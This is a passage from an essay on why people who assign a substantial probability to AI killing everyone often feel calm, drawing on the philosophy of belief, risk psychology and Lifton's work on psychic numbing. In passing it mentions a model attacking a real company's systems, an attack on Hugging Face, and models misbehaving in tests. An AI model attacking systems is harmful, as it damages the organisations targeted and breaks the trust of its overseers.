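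On Gendler's account, belief goes with considered judgement, so someone who judges that AI may kill everyone believes it, even if their automatic responses are those of a person in no danger. Other philosophers disagree about cases where judgement and automatic response conflict. Schwitzgebel describes David Hunter as judging belief by what people do rather than what they sincerely say, Darrell Rowbottom as holding that people's beliefs shift with the context, and Brie Gertler as attributing both of the contradictory beliefs. Schwitzgebel himself thinks that the question sometimes has no yes-or-no answer. He imagines a Stoic who sincerely judges that death is not bad and can recite the arguments, but trembles on the battlefield. *In Between* (2001) describes a person as being in an in-between state of belief when it is not quite accurate to say either that they believe something or that they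 fail to believe it.

Schwitzgebel resists Gendler's view because he thinks considered judgement and automatic response are not so separate. People often reach their explicit opinions by habit or out of loyalty, and they often adjust their habits quickly when the facts change. He suggests describing which tendencies a person has without ruling on whether they believe, although a simple answer may do for a particular purpose. For example, "he believes it" is good enough for a debate organiser who wants to know which side Hubinger will take, but it could mislead his family if they want to know whether he is lying awake. In-between belief is compatible with almost any mixture of fear, action, bets and inference, so the concept describes a calm person well but does little to explain why they are calm.

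The other accounts lead to more definite predictions, which the table lists for someone who states a substantial p(doom) and seems calm. Gendler discusses bets directly, but most of the predictions extend the accounts beyond what their originators wrote.

| What the person has | Fear | Action | Bets | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notional assent | Little, until they picture the danger | Little | At the stated odds | Good, but abstract |
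| Acceptance without belief | None needed | Thorough, within the chosen task | At the odds they privately feel | Thorough, within the chosen task |
| Belief with a reassuring alief | Little in safe surroundings | Deliberate choices fit the belief, habits may not | At the stated odds | Good |
| Reflective belief | Little | Mostly when the subject comes up | At the stated odds, if asked | Rarely reaches everyday plans |
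| Something like religious credence | Present in some settings only | Present in some settings only | Poor outside those settings | Elaborate, with few practical results |
| Belief in belief | More of seeming complacent than of AI | Mostly declarations | Reluctant, with excuses ready | That of someone who expects no catastrophe |

### A 10% p(doom) and a pension

A forty-year-old who gives a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years still has reason to pay into a pension, because by their own estimate there is a 90% chance that this won't happen. Critics may see the contributions as proof that the person doesn't believe the estimate. However, roughly one in ten forty-year-olds in rich countries die before retirement age anyway, and nobody treats their pension contributions as proof that they don't believe they could die early. The extra risk makes saving about a tenth less worthwhile,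 which might lead someone to save slightly less, or to change nothing if their employer matches their contributions.

Someone who bets on extinction cannot collect if they win, so the doubter usually pays first and the believer repays a larger sum later if everyone is still alive. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind in 2017. For someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, a fair exchange would be £100 now for £111 in ten years, plus ordinary interest, which is equivalent to borrowing at about one percentage point a year above the normal rate. Even a person who fully believed the 10% figure and thought only about money would therefore handle money almost exactly as their neighbours do.

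The test gives a much clearer result at a p(doom) of 90%. The fair repayment on £100 is then £1,000 plus interest, so the believer should be willing to borrow at roughly 26 percentage points a year above the normal rate. Someone who says 90% but still pays as much as they can into a pension needs to explain why.

A steady 10% also differs from half-belief as Price describes it in his lecture *Half-Belief*. If he moderately expects a letter tomorrow morning, his expectation stays the same all day unless he learns something new, but a half-belief disappears when circumstances change, even if the evidence has not. A man who normally avoids walking under ladders will walk under one without a qualm if he is about to miss his train. A p(doom) that was 10% at work but nearly zero when the person made financial decisions would indicate half-belief about AI.

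The saver's other beliefs provide a more revealing test. People who give a 10% chance of extinction within a decade often think it much more likely that AI will outperform people at nearly everything in that time. That would affect pensions, careers and children's education even if everyone survived. Someone who says this but plans for the 2050s as if they will resemble the 2010s is like Ben, another of Schwitzgebel's characters. Ben reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month and understands at once that he must take another route. But he drives towards the bridge the next morning, and again the morning after. It also doesn't occur to him that his new route would take him past the dry cleaner's.

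Ben fails to carry what he knows into his plans because he forgets it, and fear has nothing to do with it. Other people may keep a belief out of their decisions because it is unwelcome, which is called compartmentalisation. If a calm person's reasoning about AI stops in this way wherever it touches their own life, that is better evidence of incomplete belief than the calm itself. It would also be more than what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes as the gut lagging behind the head, because the reasoning itself would be incomplete.

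### Declining to be moved

Some people who cannot fault the AI argument deliberately hold back from believing it. Scott Alexander called this habit "epistemic learned helplessness" in a 2013 essay of that title. He described being convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history, then just as thoroughly by its critics, and then by the replies to the critics. He concluded that on this subject, his being convinced was almost no evidence that a claim was true. If false arguments sound as good to someone as true ones, that person should ignore how good an argument sounds and keep their earlier beliefs. Alexander thinks most people are right to treat clever arguments for strange conclusions this way.

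A rough calculation shows how this might work with AI. Suppose that one in twenty of the startling conclusions a person hears is true, and that they can find no flaw in 80% of the arguments for true conclusions and 40% of the arguments for false ones. Out of 1,000 such arguments, they will be unable to fault 40 with true conclusions and 380 with false ones. The chance that an argument they can't fault has a true conclusion is therefore 40 in 420, or just under 10%. This person can say "I can't find anything wrong with it, and I'd put it at about 10%" and fully believe it. They are calmer than the argument seems to warrant because they allow for how often good-sounding arguments have misled people like them.

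This defence suits a newcomer better than an expert. Someone whose job is to assess AI systems ought to be able to tell good arguments about them from bad ones, and if they can't, they should distrust the reassuring arguments as well. The defence also gives no one a reason to ignore other kinds of evidence, such as a model attacking a real company's systems. And it explains a lack of fear only by lowering the estimate of the risk, so someone persuaded by the argument that the chance of catastrophe is 60% can't cite their distrust of arguments to explain why they feel nothing.

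## Why abstract and unfamiliar dangers raise little fear

A person can fully believe that AI may kill everyone and not be frightened, because fear depends on more than belief. Psychologists who study risk have found that people judge a danger mostly by how likely it is and how bad it would be, but that their fear depends more on how easily they can picture the danger, how soon it is coming and whether they have lived through anything like it. If these psychologists are right, it is a mistake to assume that anyone who accepts the AI argument must be equally afraid.

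### Risk as feelings

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001), which gave this idea its name, proposes that people respond to a risk in two ways at once. It argues against the usual view in economics and decision theory, which is that people weigh outcomes and probabilities and then choose, and that any fear they feel along the way is a by-product.

A man about to board a plane may have read the accident figures and judged the flight safer than the drive to the airport, but still be afraid. His judgement has some influence on his fear, since he would feel worse if the figures were worse. But he also pictures the cabin falling, knows that take-off is ten minutes away, and remembers a rough landing last year. These thoughts make him more afraid without telling him much about the odds. His fear then makes him start to doubt the figures. Whether he boards depends on both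 the judgement and the fear, and when the two conflict, people often act on the fear.

Someone who accepts the AI argument calmly estimates the risk as high but feels little fear. Loewenstein and colleagues note that this is common. For example, people who dread flying often feel little about car accidents. They also distinguish the emotions people feel now from those they expect to feel later. Someone who says that human extinction would be horrifying may be predicting their feelings accurately while feeling no horror today.

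Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex provide strong evidence that people can understand a risk without fearing it. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues had them play a card game with four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but included occasional losses large enough that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose overall. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer. Healthy players began to sweat slightly just before they drew from a risky deck, but the patients did not. The patients understood the game and wanted to win, yet after each loss they returned to the risky decks sooner than healthy players did, and they often went bankrupt. The comparison with AI is loose, because people who calmly accept the AI argument don't have this brain damage and presumably fear other things, so their lack of fear about AI needs another explanation.

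People who accept the argument may feel little fear partly because it gives them nothing definite to picture. Eric Johnson and his colleagues found in 1993 that people would pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than for flight insurance against death from all causes, which includes terrorism. Flood insurance, by contrast, is hard to sell even when heavily subsidized. People are much more likely to buy it if they have been in a flood or know someone who has, even when compared with people who think a flood is just as likely, so experience seems to do more than raise their estimate of the risk.

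The terrorism result also applies to AI. "AI may kill everyone somehow" is more probable than any particular story of how, just as death from any cause is more probable than death from terrorism. Careful people who accept the argument often decline to name a route, because each one is unlikely and a system cleverer than they are might find one they haven't thought of. Their reasoning is good, but it leaves them with the least frightening version of the claim. AI also lacks a shared image like the mushroom cloud of nuclear war, so people who fear it might each picture something different. Even Carlsmith, who takes the argument seriously, finds an AI disaster difficult to picture.

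People may also be born readier to fear some things than others. In experiments by Susan Mineka and her colleagues, monkeys raised in cages did not fear snakes until they saw another monkey react to one in terror, after which they feared them almost at once. Watching a tape in which a monkey seemed just as afraid of a flower did not teach them to fear flowers. Loewenstein and colleagues think this helps explain why guns, cars and cigarettes frighten people so little, and they suggest that people's fear of newer risks, such as global warming, may lag behind their judgement of them. People are surely less ready to fear a data centre than a snake. But many have learned to fear nuclear power, which their ancestors never met, so this can only be part of the explanation.

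### Probability neglect

If fear comes from a mental picture, changing the odds should make little difference, because the picture stays the same. Someone who imagines winning the lottery sees much the same scene whether the chance is one in ten thousand or one in ten million. Several teams of psychologists tested this in the 1970s by telling volunteers they might receive an electric shock at the end of a countdown. The volunteers' bodies reacted more when they expected a stronger shock, but the stated probability made no difference unless it was zero. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later called this pattern probability neglect.

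In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked some people the most they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, and asked others the same about a chance of a short, painful shock.

| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The shock was 99 times as likely in the right-hand column, but people offered less than one and a half times as much to avoid it. On a simple calculation, someone who would pay $10 to avoid a near-certain shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of it. These people offered about 70 times that. The pattern also held for pleasant outcomes. Most students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but most preferred a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of the money.

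Emotion may not be the whole reason. In *Valuing Money and Things*, McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) suggest that people can easily multiply $20 by 1%, but a shock gives them no number to multiply. Later researchers tried to make the outcomes more comparable. Makani (2024) describes an experiment in which Thorsten Pachur and his colleagues asked Swiss students what they would pay to avoid side effects of medicines, such as memory loss and diarrhoea, then used each student's prices to build matching choices about money. In studies of this kind, people have generally made worse choices when the outcomes were emotional. These studies still compare money with something else, so the lack of a number to multiply could explain part of this result too. It can't explain the countdown experiments, where nobody had to name a price.

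These findings suggest that someone whose p(doom) rises from 5% to 20% may feel hardly any different, even though the change should matter a great deal to their plans. They also suggest that two researchers whose estimates differ by a factor of ten may be equally calm. The findings do not explain why either researcher is calm, since the volunteers waiting for a shock were tense at every probability above zero.

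### Description and experience

People respond differently to risks they read about and risks they learn about through experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave students choices such as losing 3 points for certain or taking a 10% chance of losing 32. One group read the odds. The other group could press two unmarked buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what each produced, before making one choice that counted. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had tried the buttons.

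Much of the difference came from small samples. The students typically pressed about 15 times, or seven or eight times per button. Anyone who tries a 10% risk seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss, and so may reasonably think the gamble is safe. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled many later experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* and confirmed the difference, though its size depends on the kind of choice.

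Elke Weber, who worked on both this experiment and *Risk as Feelings*, applied the two ideas to climate in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk: Why Global Warming Does Not Scare Us (Yet)* (2006). Most people in rich countries knew about climate change from scientists' statistics. They themselves experienced ordinary weather, in which a slow trend is very hard to notice. Weber argued that delayed risks known through abstract statistics do not set off the visceral reaction that would alarm people into acting. The "yet" refers to the possibility that disasters would supply the missing experience, although she thought it would then be late to act. Her paper argues from other people's findings, so it doesn't directly show that lack of experience kept people calm.

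Hardly anyone has experienced an AI disaster, so people know the danger by description, but they also have a great deal of experience with AI, nearly all of it harmless. Without that experience, the button experiment would suggest that people give an AI catastrophe too much weight, because the students who knew the danger by description were the cautious ones. In the experiment's terms, someone who uses a chatbot twenty times a day presses the button more than 7,000 times a year without losing anything that matters. They may know that they can learn little from today's chatbot about a future system that improves itself, but Weber argues that experience shapes feeling whether or not it is relevant.

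Experience is especially misleading about human extinction because extinction would leave no survivors to remember it. A town that floods every fifty years has old people who remember the last flood. People can experience smaller AI disasters, though. The forum writer who became afraid after the attack on Hugging Face had in effect seen the button produce a loss for the first time.

### Near and distant threats

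Fear also rises as a threat gets closer, even if the odds stay the same. In 1971, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers that they would receive a strong shock in 3, 6 or 12 minutes. Those with 12 minutes to wait had slower heartbeats on average than the other two groups. In an experiment by Ned Welch, students could earn $1 by agreeing to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 declined. Telling the joke was presumably no riskier when the day came, but when Welch let everyone reconsider, six of the nine backed out and none of the 49 volunteered.

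Threats at different distances also produce different behaviour and seem to involve different parts of the brain. Michael Fanselow, who studied fear in rats, described how a rat living where a predator might appear changes when and how it feeds, even if it has not met one. It freezes once it notices a predator, and runs or fights when the predator is about to strike. Mobbs, Petrovic and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in people in *When Fear Is Near* (2007). Volunteers in a brain scanner moved a marker through a maze while a computer-controlled predator chased it, and they could get a painful shock if the predator caught it. While the predator was far away, activity was greater in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps people weigh options. As the predator closed in, activity shifted to the periaqueductal grey, a small area of the midbrain that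 controls freezing and flight.

"Far away" in this experiment meant a few seconds, whereas an AI catastrophe may come within ten years. The result therefore doesn't show that people process AI risk only in the front of the brain. A person facing that risk is more like Fanselow's rat when it has met no predator and only feeds more cautiously. In people, the equivalent would be planning and perhaps worry, without a racing heart.

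An AI catastrophe also has no known date. A forecast of "within ten years" does not count down like the minutes in Breznitz's experiment, because someone who makes it this year may well repeat it next year. This explanation could be tested on people who do expect a particular date. If a researcher thinks superintelligence will arrive in 2029, their fear should rise through 2028 even if their p(doom) stays the same.

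Writers often use construal level theory, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed, to explain why distant dangers raise little fear. According to the theory, people think about an event more abstractly when it is further away in time or space, is less likely, or involves people less like themselves. For example, someone might think of rest and sun when a holiday is months away, but of passports and a 5 a.m. taxi the day before they leave. By this reasoning, people would think of a remote and improbable AI disaster abstractly, and so would feel little fear of it.

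The theory has done badly in recent tests. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested it in 78 laboratories with 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between two descriptions of everyday actions. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house", the more abstract answer. Some imagined doing these things tomorrow and others next year. In Liberman and Trope's original experiment, with 32 people, those who imagined next year gave more abstract answers by 0.92 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 in the new one. If one person is picked at random from each group, the person thinking of next year would give the more abstract answers about 74% of the time in the original and about 52% in the replication, where 50% would mean no effect.

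The results for the other kinds of distance were no stronger. The effect of distance in space fell from 0.55 to 0.04. Helping a friend with a 5% rather than a 95% chance of moving house made a difference of 0.03. Imagining someone unlike oneself had an effect of 0.27 in the opposite direction to the one predicted, but this disappeared once Calderon and colleagues accounted for some answers sounding more positive than others.

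A commentary defending the theory, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, blames inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing or weak instructions, and reports a new experiment in which distance in time did have an effect. Some of these complaints may be fair, but another project had much the same result. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples two and a half times as large, 6,513 people in all, and 19 failed to replicate. The theory is therefore a poor basis for explaining people's calm about AI. An AI catastrophe is abstract simply because nobody knows the details. The finding that fear grows as a threat approaches does not depend on the theory, since Breznitz and Welch measured heartbeats and broken promises rather than how abstractly people were thinking.

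### The affect heuristic and the map of dread

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues proposed that people often judge how risky something is by how they feel about it, which they call the affect heuristic. Slovic and Ellen Peters summarise the research in *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006). Risks and benefits tend to go together, because people put up with a dangerous activity only if it brings them something. Yet people see more useful things as less risky, because the things they like seem both useful and safe. Slovic's group found that telling people about a technology's benefits could lower their estimate of its risks, even though they had learned nothing about the risks.

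Wiggins uses the heuristic to explain why AI doesn't frighten people. He imagines a new kind of nuclear power that would supply cheap energy everywhere but have a 10% chance of killing all human life within the next 50 years. He thinks most people would want to hold off. The word "nuclear" brings bombs and meltdowns to mind, whereas AI suggests something that makes the day a little easier, or at worst the film *Terminator 2*.

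He is probably right about the associations, but they explain low estimates of risk better than they explain the gap between belief and fear. If people judged AI purely by how they felt about it, those who found it pleasant would also think it safe, and their p(doom) would be low. But some people like using AI and still say that it may kill everyone. They must have reached their estimate some other way, by following an argument or trusting someone who had. *Risk as Feelings* addresses this case directly because it allows judgement and feeling to differ, while the affect heuristic mostly describes how they come to agree.

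Slovic also helped to study how people see different hazards. In the original 1978 study, summarised in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, people rated 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether the risk was voluntary, new, or known to science. Many of the ratings were correlated, and researchers have since reduced them to two main scales. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and catastrophic, and unfamiliarity is high for those that seem new, hard to observe and slow to take effect. Nuclear power scored high on both, and the public considered it very risky.

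People who accept the argument for AI catastrophe describe a hazard that would be uncontrollable, involuntary and fatal to everyone, and that even experts do not understand. It would belong in the furthest corner of this map. The map predicts that such a hazard would alarm people, which makes their calm more puzzling.

In April 2025, for *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers to rate seven digital hazards, including malware, phishing and generative AI. The workers rated AI high on dread and as the least familiar of the seven. Yet when they rated how risky each hazard was, they put AI and internet browsing lowest.

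One reason for the mismatch is that the scale's "dread" score only partly measures feeling. One of its five questions was about whether the risk was common or terrifying. The other four were about whether its effects were controllable, how many people it exposed, whether it was fatal and whether people took it on voluntarily. Someone could answer those four from general knowledge without feeling alarmed. Unfamiliarity had little to do with how risky the workers thought a hazard was. Carbone and colleagues asked about products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so their results do not show how people would rate a system that escaped human control.

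*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) reports a much larger set of ratings, covering 1,004 risks, including AI, from nearly 4,000 people. One broad dimension resembling dread accounted for most of the variation in the ratings, and unfamiliarity did not separate cleanly from it. This casts doubt on the map that treats dread and unfamiliarity as separate dimensions. Data collection ended in October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, so the ratings of AI do not reflect people's experience with it.

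Their nine ratings accounted for about 82% of the differences between hazards in average perceived risk. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that models of this kind leave most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. Both can be true, because averages hide the differences between people. Such a model may predict well that the public considers nuclear power riskier than bicycles, but do little to explain why one person who accepts the AI argument is frightened and a colleague is not.

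Judgement and fear seem to go together when people are asked about specific uses of AI. In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) surveyed 891 Germans about AI that approves loans, screens job applicants or treats patients. People who saw more of a threat also reported more fear. The researchers treat seeing a threat as necessary for fear but not enough to cause it. In the theory they use, people become afraid when a threat matters to them and they doubt that they can deal with it. By that theory, someone who expects an AI catastrophe and sees no way to prevent it should be very afraid. However, the uses of AI in the survey involve harms that people can easily imagine, such as being turned down by a machine or given the wrong treatment.

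### The finite pool of worry

People may also be too worried about other things to worry about AI. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested in 1991 that people have limited emotional resources for coping with bad events, and Weber applied the idea to climate change under the name "finite pool of worry". On this view, as people worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. Her main example was farmers in the Argentine Pampas. When a forecast made them more worried about the climate, they became less worried about politics, although the political situation had not improved.

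The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a much better test because a huge new worry arrived everywhere at once. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry in 2019 to 2021 Twitter discussions* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022) reports fewer Twitter posts about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, and presents this as evidence for a finite pool of worry. But people who post less about climate change may be just as worried about it and have something else to talk about.

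Researchers who asked people directly found little sign of a finite pool. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, a few months into the pandemic. Their concern about climate change had barely fallen, and they rated it a bigger threat than COVID-19. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber herself, measured attention and worry separately. Attention to climate change fell as the pandemic grew, but worry about it did not, and people more worried about one threat tended to be more worried about the other.

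Studies of concern about AI also provide evidence against a finite pool of worry. Clearer Thinking, a group that runs online studies of reasoning, asked people about 16 concerns over AI and found that those who were more concerned about one were generally more concerned about the rest. This is weak evidence, because anxious people may have larger pools. In a more convincing experiment, University of Zurich researchers showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms, such as lost jobs, than about threats to human survival. Those who read headlines about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about the immediate harms.

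So it is unlikely that worry about rent and wars has used up the fear that people would otherwise feel about AI. Limited attention is a more plausible explanation. A woman whose mother is in hospital may go weeks without thinking about superintelligence, and she can't be afraid of it while she is thinking about something else. This explains why people seldom feel afraid, but not why they stay calm when somebody brings the subject up.

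### Once there is a picture

Probability neglect complicates all these explanations. If people stay calm because they lack a vivid image of the danger, then such an image should frighten them badly at almost any probability. Someone who gives AI a 1% chance of killing everyone should become nearly as afraid as someone who says 50%. The number of deaths might hardly matter either, since people are notoriously insensitive to that as well. There should therefore be long periods of calm interrupted by sudden alarm. Loewenstein and colleagues describe public panics that follow this pattern. A vivid case sets one off, though the underlying risk has usually not changed, and the concern collapses as quickly as it came.

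This makes the theory hard to refute. A critic could fairly complain that it fits any result, since its defenders can always say that calm people lack an image and frightened people have found one. To test it, researchers would have to measure how vividly people picture an AI catastrophe before asking how afraid they are, and compare people who give the same p(doom). People with more vivid imagery salivate more when they think of their favourite food and can raise their heart rate further by imagining. If the theory is right, they should also be more afraid of AI than other people who think it equally dangerous.

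Millions of people have watched machines exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, in great detail, and gone home unworried. This is a reason to doubt that vivid images are enough to make people fear a danger. A reasonable explanation is that viewers took the films for fiction, and that an image has to seem like something that could happen to the person imagining it. But then fear still depends partly on belief, because what people think is true affects how real an image seems to them. The explanation also leaves open whether a more realistic film or scenario would cause more fear.

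The theory that abstract and unfamiliar dangers raise little fear fits newcomers best. Someone who first heard about p(doom) last month has an argument, a number and experience of AI as a helpful app on their phone, so strong fear would be surprising. The theory fits less well with a researcher who has spent five years writing detailed scenarios in which AI kills everyone, has watched models misbehave in tests and expects the worst before 2030. This researcher has mental images of the danger, some relevant experience and an approximate date. If they are calm too, a lack of mental images can't be the reason.

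## Psychic numbing, from Hiroshima survivors to the nuclear age

A researcher who can picture an AI catastrophe in detail and still feels calm may be suppressing fear without knowing it. The best-known account of how this could happen is psychic numbing, the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's term for a reduced capacity to feel in the face of mass death or its threat. He first described it in survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, and later said it also affected the American public, hardly any of whom had been near a nuclear explosion. The evidence for numbing is much stronger for the survivors than for the public, and people who are calm about AI have more in common with the public.

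### What survivors told Lifton

Lifton began his interviews in 1962. According to *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"*, a history of psychological research on the bombings, he was struck that nobody had attempted a comprehensive psychological study in the seventeen years since the attack. He interviewed dozens of survivors and published the results as *Death in Life* in 1968.

Survivors told him that their feelings shut down very quickly, although they knew what was happening around them. One man whom the authorities put to work on mass cremations said he handled the corpses like freight, with almost no emotion. A doctor wrote in his diary that he had come to see death as ordinary and thought a family lucky if it had lost only two members.

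Lifton called the immediate reaction "psychic closing-off" and used "numbing" for the state that could follow and last much longer. He thought it protected people by letting them deny what they saw, as if to say, "If I feel nothing, then death is not taking place," and by sparing them a sense of complete helplessness. He described it as a reversible kind of death that people underwent to avoid a permanent one.

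Numbing also did harm. The man who had handled the corpses was horrified years later by how businesslike he had been. Lifton (2025) describes traumatised Vietnam War veterans in whom numbing, "the inability or disinclination to feel", alternated with considerable anxiety. On his account, then, numbing does not reliably keep a person calm.

Lifton relied on memories that were seventeen years old, and his interpretation had early critics. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that he made the survivors out to be neurotics and belittled what they had understood for themselves. But psychiatrists now recognise emotional numbing as a common symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder. Patients lose interest in things they used to enjoy, feel detached from other people and have a narrower range of emotions. So even someone who doubts Lifton's explanation has good reason to accept that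 overwhelming experience can numb people.

Lifton noticed a milder version of this numbing in himself. The first interviews left him profoundly shocked, but within a few days the same kinds of horrors affected him less. He had not been in Hiroshima when the bomb fell and was in no danger as he listened, so feeling can fade even in people who only hear about a catastrophe, although Lifton heard about it for hours at a time from survivors.

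### From survivors to people under threat

By 1982 Lifton was writing about people who had never been bombed. *Beyond psychic numbing*, published that year, moves from the lesson of Hiroshima to the psychological effects of stockpiling nuclear weapons. In an interview on *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, a Columbia University web page about his work, he says that after Hiroshima many people sensed that the bomb could end the world, and that the hydrogen bomb later made this literally possible. He says people took this in but suppressed it with "a considerable amount of psychic numbing", so that it "simply became outside of awareness".

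He thought people were still partly aware that a nuclear holocaust could happen, so he did not consider this pure denial. The authorities employed various experts, even psychiatrists and theologians, to make Americans less afraid of the weapons, but he thought people would have tended towards numbing anyway. He also thought numbing made them less safe, because some nuclear fear is appropriate. Numbing at least spared survivors in the ruins some pain when they could do little about the bomb, but a voter in 1982 might still have helped to prevent a war.

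Lifton extended the idea to people who handle terrible things at work. In Being Fully Human's *InnerViews* (2021), he warns of "considerable psychic numbing on the part of professionals" as their work becomes more technical. A surgeon who felt everything the patient's family felt would find it hard to operate, and someone who plans nuclear strikes may need similar distance. But the surgeon sees blood every day and must have got used to it. The planner may have seen only maps and tables, so the planner's calm could just as well come from having nothing frightening to look at.

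The same doubt applies to the public. A man who feels nothing while burning his neighbours' bodies is plainly missing a normal response, but showing that a voter in Ohio is numb about nuclear war requires showing that the voter would otherwise be afraid. Lifton contrasts the survivors' "bodily wisdom" with "mere intellectual awareness" in an essay published by the Hiroshima Peace Media Center. If most Americans only ever had intellectual awareness of the bomb, they may have had little feeling to shut down.

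(The psychologist Paul Slovic also uses the term "psychic numbing". Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, study its effect on support for nuclear strikes, but Slovic's numbing mainly concerns how people respond to large numbers of deaths.)

### What Americans said about nuclear war

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the social psychologist Susan Fiske collected evidence on ordinary Americans from more than 50 studies going back to 1945. People's answers had changed little in forty years, and they differed surprisingly little by age, sex, income or politics.

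The typical American expected nuclear war to be horrific but thought it fairly unlikely within ten years. Estimates of the chance of war within a lifetime were higher, averaging one in three in a Pittsburgh survey and one in two in a Chicago survey. About 70% rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Fiske concluded that people were in effect giving themselves about one chance in three of dying in a nuclear attack.

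When interviewers asked what emotions nuclear war brought to mind, people typically mentioned fear, terror and worry. But most seldom thought about it and worried little about it. Although 77% wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their arsenals, most had never signed a petition or written a letter about the issue.

People also rarely brought up nuclear war unprompted. Elder tested university students for spontaneous concern about it in 1965, and only about 8% showed any. When Mayton and Delamater repeated the test in 1986, fear of war was much more in the news, but the figure was still only about 18%. Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick found in 1986 that few members of the wider public named nuclear war when interviewers asked for the most important problem facing the country.

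That question may have steered people away from naming nuclear war, since a war that hasn't started is not obviously a problem the country has today. Yeager, Larson and Krosnick later tested the effect of wording in an experiment on climate change. Respondents who were asked the usual question rarely mentioned global warming or the environment, but those were the most common answers when others were asked for the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody did anything to stop it. So failing to name a danger in answer to the usual question is poor evidence of being numb to it.

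Fiske illustrated the gap between belief and feeling with a friend who had cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend understood the diagnosis, seldom worried and went on with her life. Some people called her brave, while others said she was suppressing her fear. Fiske meant her to represent the average American. But Fiske also said that most people would be very upset by a cancer diagnosis with those odds, and asked why nuclear war did not upset them as much.

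Timing explains part of the difference. If the cancer would kill within five years or not at all, a one-in-three chance of dying is about 8% a year. For someone with forty years left to live, a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in that time is only about 1% a year, which is close to the yearly risk implied by Hubinger's estimate for AI. By this calculation, the average person in Pittsburgh in the early 1980s lived with about as much danger as the AI risk that makes Hubinger's calm seem so strange.

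### Reasons for calm other than numbing

The main objection to Lifton's account of the public is that people may have felt little for ordinary reasons, such as not paying attention, thinking they could do nothing, or considering war unlikely. Fiske (1987), in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, argued that much of the public's response matched what researchers find with other political issues, so the gap between horrific beliefs and weak feelings was "not at all surprising". Most people pay little attention to politics. She also warned psychologists who were alarmed about nuclear war not to assume that everyone else must be too, deep down.

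The history of the subject gives her some support. Just after the war, psychologists expected the public to fear the bomb and tried to calm it. They soon did less of this because people were less concerned than they had expected. This fits badly with Lifton's account, in which the public felt the full horror early on and then pushed it out of awareness. He could reply that the numbing had already set in, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against him.

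Hamilton and his colleagues found that people with quite different views of nuclear war could be equally calm. Fiske, who called these findings preliminary, reports five outlooks:

| Outlook | View of nuclear war | Reported feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Romanticist | Human goodness will prevent it | Little anxiety or worry |
| Altruistic fatalist | Quite possible and not preventable, so do some good in the meantime | Low anxiety |
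| Deterrentist | Moderately likely | Some worry and anxiety |
| Hedonist | Very likely, so enjoy life now | Moderate worry and anxiety |
| Disarmist | Something to think about often | The most worry and anxiety |

The romanticists' calm follows from their belief that war was unlikely, and the fatalists' may follow from their sense that nothing could be done. The hedonists fit Lifton's theory best, since they thought war very likely and said it affected them a great deal, yet were only moderately worried. Some romanticists, though, might have believed in human goodness because the alternative was too frightening, and a questionnaire would not reveal that.

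*The possibility of nuclear war*, a small study of 116 adults, also found that people's emotional responses were related to how likely they thought war was and whether they believed citizens' efforts could help. The sample was better educated than the country as a whole, and the paper includes a caution about its results.

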